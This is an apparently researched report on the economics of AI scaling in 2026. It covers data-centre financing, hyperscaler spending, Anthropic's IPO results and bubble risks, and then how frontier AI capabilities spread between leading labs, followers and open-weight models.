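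Public opposition could cause longer delays. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, voters backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028 at risk, though most of the affected projects may still go ahead (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI assessed technical feasibility and did not estimate losses of this kind.

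#### Chips and memory

In 2024 the main limits on chip supply were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers have since greatly expanded production. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of two million H100s. Epoch AI calculates that this was twice the previous quarter's total.

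Memory accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, has named memory and storage prices as a reason for higher spending in 2027. She explains in UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the planned $50 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

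#### Data

At the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind used for Chinchilla, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model of about 41 trillion parameters on some 800 trillion tokens. That many tokens is twice the low end of Epoch AI's estimated supply, but only 4% of the high end. A developer that used the same compute to train a smaller model on 2,000 tokens per parameter would need ten times as much data.

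Epoch AI's estimate of the data supply is wide because it had to guess how much of the web is good enough to train on, how often developers can reuse it, and how much images, audio and video help. It counted about 500 trillion words on the indexed web and thought other media might triple the usable data. The range excludes synthetic data, which Epoch AI suspected could add a lot.

None of these physical limits clearly prevents another few years of growth. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons the trend could break.

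### From cash flow to debt

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. The Financial Times estimates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion in 2025 on capital expenditure (capex), which covers long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion. In the third quarter alone they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

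Until recently these companies could pay for data centres out of their profits. The combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which cites the Financial Times.

| Company | 2026 capex plan in January, $bn | 2026 capex plan in October, $bn | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026, $bn |
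|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | +18.6 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | −2.1 |

Meta had its first quarter of negative free cash flow as a public company. The big technology companies are still very profitable because they spread the cost of a chip over several years in their accounts, even though they have to pay the supplier now. But a company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027.

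Plans for 2027 are larger still. Bank of America estimates that hyperscaler capex could reach $1,163 billion, about $163 billion more than the cash available to pay for it. Alphabet's chief financial officer has promised a large increase without giving a number, though UDN puts it above $300 billion. UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) reports that Oracle, by contrast, expects its capex to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and then fall. After that, Oracle intends to fund its own growth.

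Some of this spending would be hard to cancel. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. These commitments keep chip orders coming after a company becomes less optimistic, but they also mean that a sudden fall in revenue would do the company more harm.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

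AI companies usually describe their sales by run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A fast-growing company that earns $1 billion in December has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it earned only $4 billion over the whole year. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its booked revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined was $5.0 billion.

The booked figure comes from the prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, against $1.2 billion a year earlier. An updated filing reported $33.2 billion for the first nine months, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was therefore about $16.9 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion.

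Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but about $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and the value of what it owed them rose with its valuation. Its ordinary operations made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, their first in the six quarters the filing covers.

Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its costs of serving customers and training models. *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that second-quarter revenue was nearly 15 times what it was a year earlier, while compute and infrastructure costs were four times what they were. This is the best evidence so far that scaling can pay for itself, though it comes from one company in one exceptional year.

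Anthropic's compute commitments are much larger than its revenue. Kahawatungu adds up the compute contracts named in the prospectus and gets roughly $637 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate the contracts would last 16 years. Anthropic has to keep growing to use what it has agreed to buy, and it warns in the prospectus that its growth rate "may not be sustainable".

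OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026. Later figures in the press rely on unnamed sources. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for 2026, about twice its annualized revenue in February.

#### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

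Anthropic could not have bought its new hardware with its own money. Epoch AI traces nearly $50 billion of debt for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use. Investors arranged much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

For the chips, a company created solely for this deal borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt's worth of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money by having the chips sold. Broadcom has promised to cover remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

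Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The lenders who provided the last $4.5 billion asked for 8.5% because they get no help from Broadcom and are repaid last. Five data-centre projects borrowed another $15.2 billion on similar terms, with Google supporting the rent.

Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Investors have since become much less generous. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that by 25 November, bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had fallen so far in price that they yielded almost 18%. CoreWeave has large debts of its own, so Anthropic's suppliers would probably borrow at lower rates. But a company in CoreWeave's position can no longer borrow on the terms that Epoch AI described.

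### What one data centre has to earn

A rough sum shows what customers would have to pay for this investment to break even. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. The other numbers here are assumptions:

- Servers account for $25 billion of the cost and last five years.
- Buildings and power equipment account for the other $13 billion and last 15 years.
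- Investors require a return of 10% a year.
- The AI company keeps 40% of its revenue after paying for compute, to cover staff, sales and profit. Anthropic kept about 41% in the third quarter.

If an asset costs K, lasts n years and must return r a year, the yearly payment that covers both the cost and the return is

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

This gives $6.6 billion a year for the servers and $1.7 billion for the rest. Running costs bring the total to $9.2 billion. Since compute can take only 60% of revenue, customers must pay about $15.3 billion a year per gigawatt. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

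| Assumption changed | Yearly cost of compute, $bn | Customer revenue needed, $bn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 15.3 |
| Servers last 3 years | 12.7 | 21.1 |
| Servers last 8 years | 7.3 | 12.2 |
| Return of 6% | 8.2 | 13.6 |
| Return of 18% | 11.4 | 19.1 |
| AI company keeps 30% | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| AI company keeps 50% | 9.2 | 18.4 |

Over these ranges, the required revenue depends most on how long the servers last. Shortening their life from five years to three raises it more than even CoreWeave's 18% yield does. Servers wear out or become outdated so quickly that most of the yearly payment goes toward replacing them rather than toward the investor's return. A chip may still work after five years, but it earns little if newer ones do the same job with much less electricity. This exposure is growing, since short-lived equipment now makes up about 75% of Microsoft's capex, up from 50% a year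 earlier.

If the four largest spenders put all of the $730 billion they plan for 2026 into such data centres, they would build about 19 GW. Customers would have to pay about $295 billion more each year, or between $235 billion and $405 billion depending on how long servers last. The figure for AI alone would be lower, because some of the money goes into ordinary cloud services.

At an annual rate, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is less than a quarter of the $295 billion. If it tripled over the next 12 months, it would cover about two-thirds of that total; it grew about 12-fold over the last 12 months. The investment would probably lose money if growth stopped now, even with long-lived chips, but it could pay off if growth continued for two more years, even with short-lived ones. Chip lifetime determines how much revenue the industry needs, but how long revenue keeps growing rapidly matters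 even more to whether the investment pays off.

### Is this a bubble?

In an asset bubble, prices rise far above what an investment can earn because buyers expect to resell at a higher price. Anthropic tested what the public would pay when it sold shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the price closed just above $97 on the first day, 19 November. Six days later it touched $73.85, 11% below the offer price.

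Suppliers' shares had fallen further, with the main index of American chip companies down more than 43% from its June record by 25 November. According to Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026), James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal thinks a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers has burst, but he thinks nobody can yet tell whether the larger AI boom is a bubble too.

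People who think the investment is a bubble point to the gap between spending and revenue. Fakti.bg cites an Axios report that technology companies could invest up to $7 trillion in infrastructure by 2030, against forecast revenue of at most $3.6 trillion from it. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank cites a lower figure, about $5.5 trillion, for capital spending by the largest American technology companies. Comparing spending and revenue up to the same date is unfair, since a data centre finished in 2029 will earn most of its money later. But the revenue also has to cover running costs, so the gap is large by any reasonable accounting.

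They also worry about circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customer. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it on that maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, and its share price may rise, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. Anthropic's chip deal is somewhat similar, because Broadcom supplies the chips and guarantees most of the debt that pays for them. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose future orders and have to pay the lenders at the same time. Google has invested in Anthropic, supplies its computing and supports the rent on its data centres.

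The European Central Bank warned that such links make AI debt harder to understand, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Separate companies also took on some of the debt, so an investor can't see from a technology company's balance sheet how much the company might have to pay in a crisis.

The opposing case is based on demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that even record spending was not buying enough computing power to serve every customer. The price of compute was falling, but use was rising faster, so total spending kept going up. Later results fit this account. Revenue from Microsoft's Azure cloud service rose 48% in the year to the third quarter, and revenue from Amazon's rose 39%. Today's chips are in heavy use, whereas builders in earlier investment booms often ended up with assets that nobody wanted to use.

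Circular financing is also less worrying when some of the money comes from outside the circle. More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Few of them are its suppliers, though some may be software startups that depend on the same nervous investors.

High demand does not settle the argument, because customers will want more computing if AI companies sell it below cost and investors cover the difference. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter is evidence that it isn't doing this, at least while its hardware is new and its sales are growing. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the same is true there. The evidence suggests that the demand is real, but that some financing depends on much more of it than anyone has yet seen. Croucher similarly calls the crash a verdict on how companies have financed AI rather than on the technology.

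### When spending stops multiplying

Even a profitable industry can't keep doubling its investment for long. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and others argue that spending on AI can't keep multiplying past about 2030. By May 2026, worldwide capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. That is nearly 1% of the world's economic output, and hyperscalers' capital spending has grown about 70% a year, according to ClawdBytes (2026), an automated summary of Epoch AI's article.

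If 70% more money buys 2.5 times as much computing power each year, the amount of computing power a dollar buys must grow about 1.5 times a year. Fourfold annual growth in computing power would then require spending to grow about 2.7 times a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach nearly $20 trillion in 2030, more than half of the American economy's current output. If spending grew 70% a year instead, it would reach $4.9 trillion. Epoch AI thinks the faster path would require dramatic economic changes. These could happen if AI itself made the economy grow much faster, but relying on that in a forecast means assuming much of the conclusion.

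Once budgets level off, more compute has to come from efficiency. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, turns this into a general claim. He relates logical compute, the abstract work in a scaling law, to the energy needed to do it:

energy used = logical compute / efficiency

On a fixed energy budget, efficiency has to rise by the same multiple as compute. If efficiency doubles b times a year, the compute accumulated after t years, relative to the starting level, is

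1 + (2^(bt) − 1) / (b × ln 2)

Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. Accumulating that much compute would take 48 years on a fixed budget with no gains in efficiency. It would take about eight years if efficiency doubled every two years, and about six if it doubled every 16 months, the rate earlier researchers measured for image recognition between 2012 and 2019.

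Lu is right that a fixed budget makes efficiency essential, but this follows almost directly from the power law and does not show that the doublings will happen. So far, developers have also been able to spend more. Lu compares the situation to Moore's law, under which chip makers organised their work around regular doublings, and he accepts that AI has no agreed rate of this kind. In his earlier paper, *The Race to Efficiency* (2025), he allowed that limits like those on shrinking transistors might eventually require new approaches.

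### Would a crash slow AI itself?

A fall in share prices affects computing power only if it makes raising money harder or more expensive for companies. Nvidia's shares fell 23% in the same week in November that it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure of a year earlier. Companies such as CoreWeave would be affected first, and Microsoft, which still has positive free cash flow, would be affected last. But Microsoft rents capacity from these companies, so their trouble could still delay its plans.

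Total computing power would probably keep rising even if investment levelled off or halved, because the older chips would still be running. If spending levelled off and compute per dollar kept improving at the present rate, each year's new chips would add about 1.5 times as much compute as the previous year's. If spending halved in a year, that year's new chips would add roughly three-quarters as much as the previous year's.

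How much a slowdown would delay new abilities is harder to estimate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model to find out. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute and bring diminishing returns. From 2019 to 2025, both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates, and the model then implies that

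growth of time horizon = constant × growth of compute

Growth here means the rate at which a quantity's logarithm rises. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, its growth rate would halve, and a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double every 14 months. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the time horizon would double about every two years.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model on two families of open-weight language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but not in method. Estimated time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families. The largest models did somewhat worse than the trend predicts, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

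They then used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. This delay is longer because models were due to reach 80% later, so more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period.

This model may overstate the delay. It assumes that compute for experiments, not researchers' work, limits the search for better algorithms, so it excludes the possibility that automated researchers could speed up progress without more chips. There is some reason to doubt that assumption, because METR's assessment of Anthropic credits AI with most of the company's recent speed-up. But Whitfill and colleagues are probably right that there would be a delay, since even a company full of automated researchers needs chips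 to test their ideas.

### Could there be a third winter?

Kautz, the historian of AI's earlier summers, thinks a third winter is unlikely. The strongest support for his view is that customers now pay far more for AI than they did in either earlier summer. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone earned $1 billion every five or six days, roughly what companies worldwide spent on AI in all of 1985. Even if its revenue fell by half, it would still have far more to spend on research than the DARPA-funded laboratories of the 1970s had. No single funder today has the power to end the summer, as government agencies could end the first one by cancelling a few grants.

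Kokotajlo's argument about spending doesn't contradict this. If investment stops multiplying around 2030, the summer's fastest growth will end, but a large industry can grow slowly for decades. A winter would require customers or lenders to leave, which could begin in several ways.

A credit crisis is one event that could end the investment. Falling share prices make it harder to raise money, so companies postpone data centres. Chip makers and power suppliers then lose orders, their shares fall, and lenders become even more cautious. Heavy borrowing makes this spiral more dangerous than it was in 2024, when the largest companies could pay for their data centres from their own cash. The events of November 2026 resemble the first stage of this spiral, though by late October the four largest spenders had barely changed their plans for the year.

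AI could also become so cheap that the companies building it lose money, much as cheap workstations ruined the makers of LISP machines. If most customers decide that last year's AI is good enough, they will need only a small part of the computing power that developers have ordered, unless they find many more uses for AI. Companies that had borrowed to build AI would then go bankrupt, even though it was more widely used than ever.

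A third possibility is that models stop improving in ways that customers will pay for. This would most resemble the earlier AI winters, but the capability scores and loss curves of 2026 show little sign of it. Governments could also restrict construction or training, which would cut investment without showing that the technology had failed.

A financial crash without a research winter seems more likely than a repeat of the AI winters that began in 1974 and 1987. After the dot-com crash of 2000, many of the companies that had laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, but the cable stayed in the ground and later owners bought it cheaply. AI chips lose value much faster than cable, so anyone who bought a failed AI company's chips would have only a few years to use them. The buyer would also need cash when everyone else was short of it.

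## Who will hold powerful AI if scaling continues, and who if it slows?

If AI investment crashed, AI chips would go to whoever still had cash, probably a few very large technology companies. If the boom continues, those same companies can outspend everyone else. In both cases, only a few companies can build the strongest models. The abilities of those models can still spread, because a developer can usually match last year's best model for far less than it cost to create.

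Holding powerful AI can mean different things. OpenAI trains its own models and decides who may use them. Google supplies some of the chips that run Anthropic's models but doesn't control the models. A hospital can download an open-weight model and run it without asking anybody, though the hospital could never have trained the model itself.

### What keeps powerful AI in few hands

Almost nobody can afford to train a frontier model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites estimates of $4.6 million for the computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. The machines are now an even larger obstacle, since a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion. A company like Anthropic can lead without owning its chips, but it then depends on suppliers such as Google, which also sells rival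 models.

Revenue widens the gap, because the company with the best model can charge more and spend the money on its next training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. OpenAI spent even more.

The leaders also have models that nobody else can use. In July 2026, Anthropic finished training one of the unreleased models that METR examined, and it had not released the model when the assessment ended in late October. Anthropic's researchers could work with the model during those months, while rivals couldn't study its answers. If a follower is four months behind the best public model, and the leader has had a better unreleased model for three months, the follower is at least seven months behind the leader.

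### How abilities spread

Training a model to a fixed standard gets cheaper every year. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, better chips and methods cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

Followers can also learn from the leader's models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The leader may have needed millions of failed attempts to find reasoning that works, but a follower can buy the finished answers. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens, would cost $100,000. American AI companies want the US government to regulate Chinese developers' use of distillation, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026). Distillation requires querying the model, so followers can't distill one that the leader keeps to itself.

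Open weights spread abilities furthest because users pay only to run the model and the developer can't take it back. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

Methods are harder to obtain than weights. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think efficiency improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies. They also warn that a rival company or state could steal a model's weights.

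### Why better efficiency helps both sides

Pilz and colleagues describe how the leader can stay ahead while its abilities spread. They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. This has an access effect, where a given level of performance costs less and more developers can reach it, and a performance effect, where a given budget buys a better model, which helps the leader too.

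Suppose only a large company can train a model that finds serious software flaws. As training becomes more efficient, a medium-sized company can do it, and later a single researcher can. By then, the large company has used the same improvements to build a stronger model. Pilz and colleagues conclude that leading developers will usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and that society has a limited time to prepare before others acquire them.

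How long that takes depends on the gap in compute and the pace of improvement. If a follower has 1/R of the leader's compute, and efficiency improves g-fold a year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

t = ln R / ln g

years. With a tenth of the leader's compute, this takes about 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, it takes about 10 months. (Estimates of the true rate vary widely.) The wait is shorter if the follower also buys more chips. The last column assumes that its training compute grows fivefold a year, the recent rate at the frontier.

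| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait if the follower's compute stays fixed | Wait if it grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 10 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 6 months |

After the 2.1 years, the follower has reached only the level where the leader began. If neither buys more chips, the leader still has ten times the follower's compute. If only the leader increases its compute, fivefold a year, its advantage grows from 10 times to about 290 times.

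Pilz and colleagues discuss several conditions that would change this result. If performance reaches a ceiling, the leader cannot improve further and others catch up. But by then customers may already depend on the leader's products and not bother to switch. In direct contests such as financial trading, the best model can win most of the reward even if it is only slightly better.

### Could the lead shrink anyway?

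The scaling laws themselves suggest that the leader's advantage might fade. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader whose spending keeps multiplying with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every training run. Both benefit from better chips and methods. The difference between their losses after t years is

ΔL = A(mᵗC₀)^−α − A((m × s)ᵗC₀)^−α

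C₀ is the compute that both can afford at the start. Shared improvements multiply effective compute by m each year, and the leader's extra spending multiplies the leader's by a further s. A and α come from the Chinchilla scaling law. Gundlach and colleagues assume that each year chips improve 1.4-fold and methods 2.8-fold, which makes m about 3.9, and that the leader's spending grows about 3.6-fold.

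The gap in loss grows at first, then shrinks as the leader runs into diminishing returns. On these assumptions, it peaks after a little over three years. The next table follows from their formula. The last column shows how long the small developer would need to reach the level the leader has at that point.

| Years since both spent $1,000 | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | Small developer's wait |
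|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 0.9 years |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.20 | 3.1 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 9.3 years |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 14 years |

After 15 years, the leader spends about 200 million times as much for a small advantage in loss. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that money may not protect a lead in the long run. But the same curves also show the small developer falling further behind in time every year, even while the gap in loss closes (last column).

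Which one matters depends on whether small differences in loss are still important near the floor. OpenAI's Pachocki expects them to be more important there. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that their result holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or on synthetic data, because such models are no longer just learning to match a fixed body of human text. They make a similar exception for competitive settings, where a tiny advantage can decide who wins.

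#### The choice of measure

A year later, members of the same group proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that the gap always vanishes in the long run if the measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test. If the measure has no limit, the gap normally vanishes only when the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute. Hardly any measure in common use grows that slowly. Capability indexes, for example, rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so developers whose budgets grow at different rates keep moving further apart on them.

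The METR-style curve used earlier to link task length with success shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the leader's model has a time horizon of 12 hours and the follower's has one of 6 hours. On one-hour tasks, the leader's model succeeds 84% of the time and the follower's 77%. If both horizons later become 100 times as long, the success rates rise to 99.1% and 98.6%, so a customer with one-hour tasks can buy the cheaper model. But the leader's horizon is then 1,200 hours and the follower's 600, a difference that matters a lot to a customer with a three-month project.

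Fogelson and colleagues compare this with chess. Engines with more computing power can keep beating weaker engines, but an engine on a cheap smartphone already beats every human player. They expect small developers to catch up in some fields and large ones to dominate in others. Their proofs concern the very long run, though, and the gap between developers on a measure with an upper limit can widen for years before it closes.

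### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models offer the best available test of these theories, because anyone can run them and compare them with closed ones. Epoch AI has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on several tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in cybersecurity. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures it using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score.

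| Measure | Lag behind the best closed models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, October 2025 | 3 months, about 7 points | Epoch AI |
| ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, 8 points | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Cybersecurity, model released June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Judging furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
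| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

General indexes show the shortest lags between open-weight and closed models. Researchers usually take an open-weight model's score and look back to when a closed model first reached it. As yaroslavvb notes, this measures the gap at that level of ability, and the best closed model may be further ahead. In June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. Similarly, an ECI gap of 8 points equals about seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The cybersecurity figures also use the look-back method, so they may understate the distance to the best closed model too.

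The lag also depends on when researchers measure it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, thinks the lag moves in cycles, growing when one laboratory finds a new way to improve models and shrinking as others work out what it did. Past releases give this some support. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a programming benchmark, found that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, a capable open one arrived within four months, though it did not fully catch up.

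Pilz and colleagues' model fits these results well, since abilities spread within months while the closed developers stay ahead. The results are weaker evidence on whether Gundlach and colleagues are right, because open-weight developers don't have fixed budgets. If they did, their lag should have grown by almost a year every year. Gundlach and colleagues' own data are mixed. On one benchmark, models sold at a fixed low price closed most of the gap with the best models, but models of a fixed size did not. That benchmark also has a maximum score, so some convergence was inevitable.

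#### Copying seems to play a part

Shared efficiency gains can't easily explain such a short lag. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and had an ECI score of 148, just below GPT-5's 150. For shared gains alone to explain this, efficiency would have to improve more than 150-fold a year.

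The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap. Moonshot may have had better methods than OpenAI for this kind of model. But followers have advantages that the formula leaves out. They know which approaches worked, they may be able to train on a stronger model's answers, and they can concentrate on the abilities that benchmarks test. The longer lags in cybersecurity and furniture assembly suggest that the general indexes somewhat overstate followers' abilities.

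A lag of six months may also be too short to protect anyone. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. An attacker only needs a model that is good enough to do this. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found the previous version, GLM-5.2, significantly weaker at cybersecurity than the best closed American models.

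### Four ways the race could go

Who ends up with powerful AI depends on what drives further progress.

#### Compute drives progress

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) make the strongest statistical case that no company or country is likely to stay in front without superior access to compute. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and used a regression to divide each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, among training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods and features specific to the model. For the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance.

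Their frontier comparison probably overstates how much of the progress came from compute. It begins with Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 a few months earlier, and ends with GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. In their data, frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold. Starting from GPT-4 would make that increase much smaller, so better methods would account for more of the progress. The data also end before reasoning models became common.

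If compute decides the race, the leaders stay ahead for as long as they can fund larger training runs from revenue and loans, and followers have to specialise or accept being behind. In that case, a slowdown in investment would slow progress at the frontier and give followers time to catch up.

#### Ideas drive progress

Mertens and colleagues found that methods matter far more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold in about two years. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, but part of that advantage comes from learning from stronger models, and so depends on someone else's compute. Efficiency also varied about 41-fold between models from the same developer, and a company that can't reliably reproduce its own best results will find it hard to build a lasting lead on them.

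Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used about 86 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out half a year later and scored about the same. If differences in method continue to matter this much at the frontier, a small laboratory with a new idea could overtake a much larger one. SemiAnalysis expects rival laboratories to copy the idea eventually, because "nothing stays secret forever". Leadership would change more often, and keeping researchers would matter more than owning data centres.

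#### AI does the research

Pilz and colleagues mention in a footnote that leaders might use advanced models as automated researchers to further improve their own efficiency. This was speculation in 2023, but it has become a practical concern now that METR has found that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

The example above assumed that everyone benefits equally from better methods. Suppose instead that the leader's methods improve sixfold a year and the follower's threefold. The leader's advantage in effective compute would double each year even if both bought chips at the same rate. A tenfold advantage would grow to fortyfold after two years, and the follower's wait to match the leader's current level would grow from 2.1 years to 3.4.

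Faster progress also widens the gap in ability, even if the lag in time stays the same. If the frontier moves twice as fast, a follower who stays six months behind is behind by twice as much ability. The lag in cybersecurity was longer in October 2026 than the general lag in spring, but the two figures come from different tests, so they don't show that AI research has begun to widen the leaders' advantage. Staff would still change companies and rivals would still learn from released models, so the lead would grow most if a company kept both its methods and its best models secret.

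#### Progress stalls

If better models stop appearing, the followers catch up and the best AI becomes an ordinary product that customers choose by price, reliability and convenience. Pilz and colleagues describe this case as a performance ceiling, and Gundlach and colleagues expect a similar outcome even if scaling continues.

A stall in funding would have a different effect from a stall in technology. If lenders withdrew while larger training runs still produced better models, only companies with their own profits could keep scaling. Independent developers might have to sell themselves to Microsoft or Google, which would leave fewer companies at the frontier than before.

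The works named in the last row of this table do not cover every consequence, so many of the entries, especially those about states, are inferences from the works' arguments.

| | Compute drives progress | Ideas drive progress | AI does the research | Progress stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading companies | Stay ahead while they can fund larger runs | Stay ahead until rivals copy the method | May pull away with unreleased models | Lose their technical lead but keep many customers |
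| Followers | Specialise or fall behind | Can overtake with a new method | Need many chips and a strong model of their own | Catch up |
| Open-weight users | Get the frontier's abilities later | Get new abilities soon, if developers keep releasing weights | Get better models but fall further behind | Have nearly the best AI |
| United States | Benefits from its companies' larger clusters | Has to attract and keep researchers | Could gain a very large lead, held by private companies | Can run more AI, but not better AI |
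| China | Stays behind until it has more chips | Can lead with fewer chips | Could fall far behind unless it automates research too | Reaches equal quality |
| Other states | Buy access or run older open models | Can afford a competitive laboratory | Depend on the leaders' decisions | Choose among similar suppliers |
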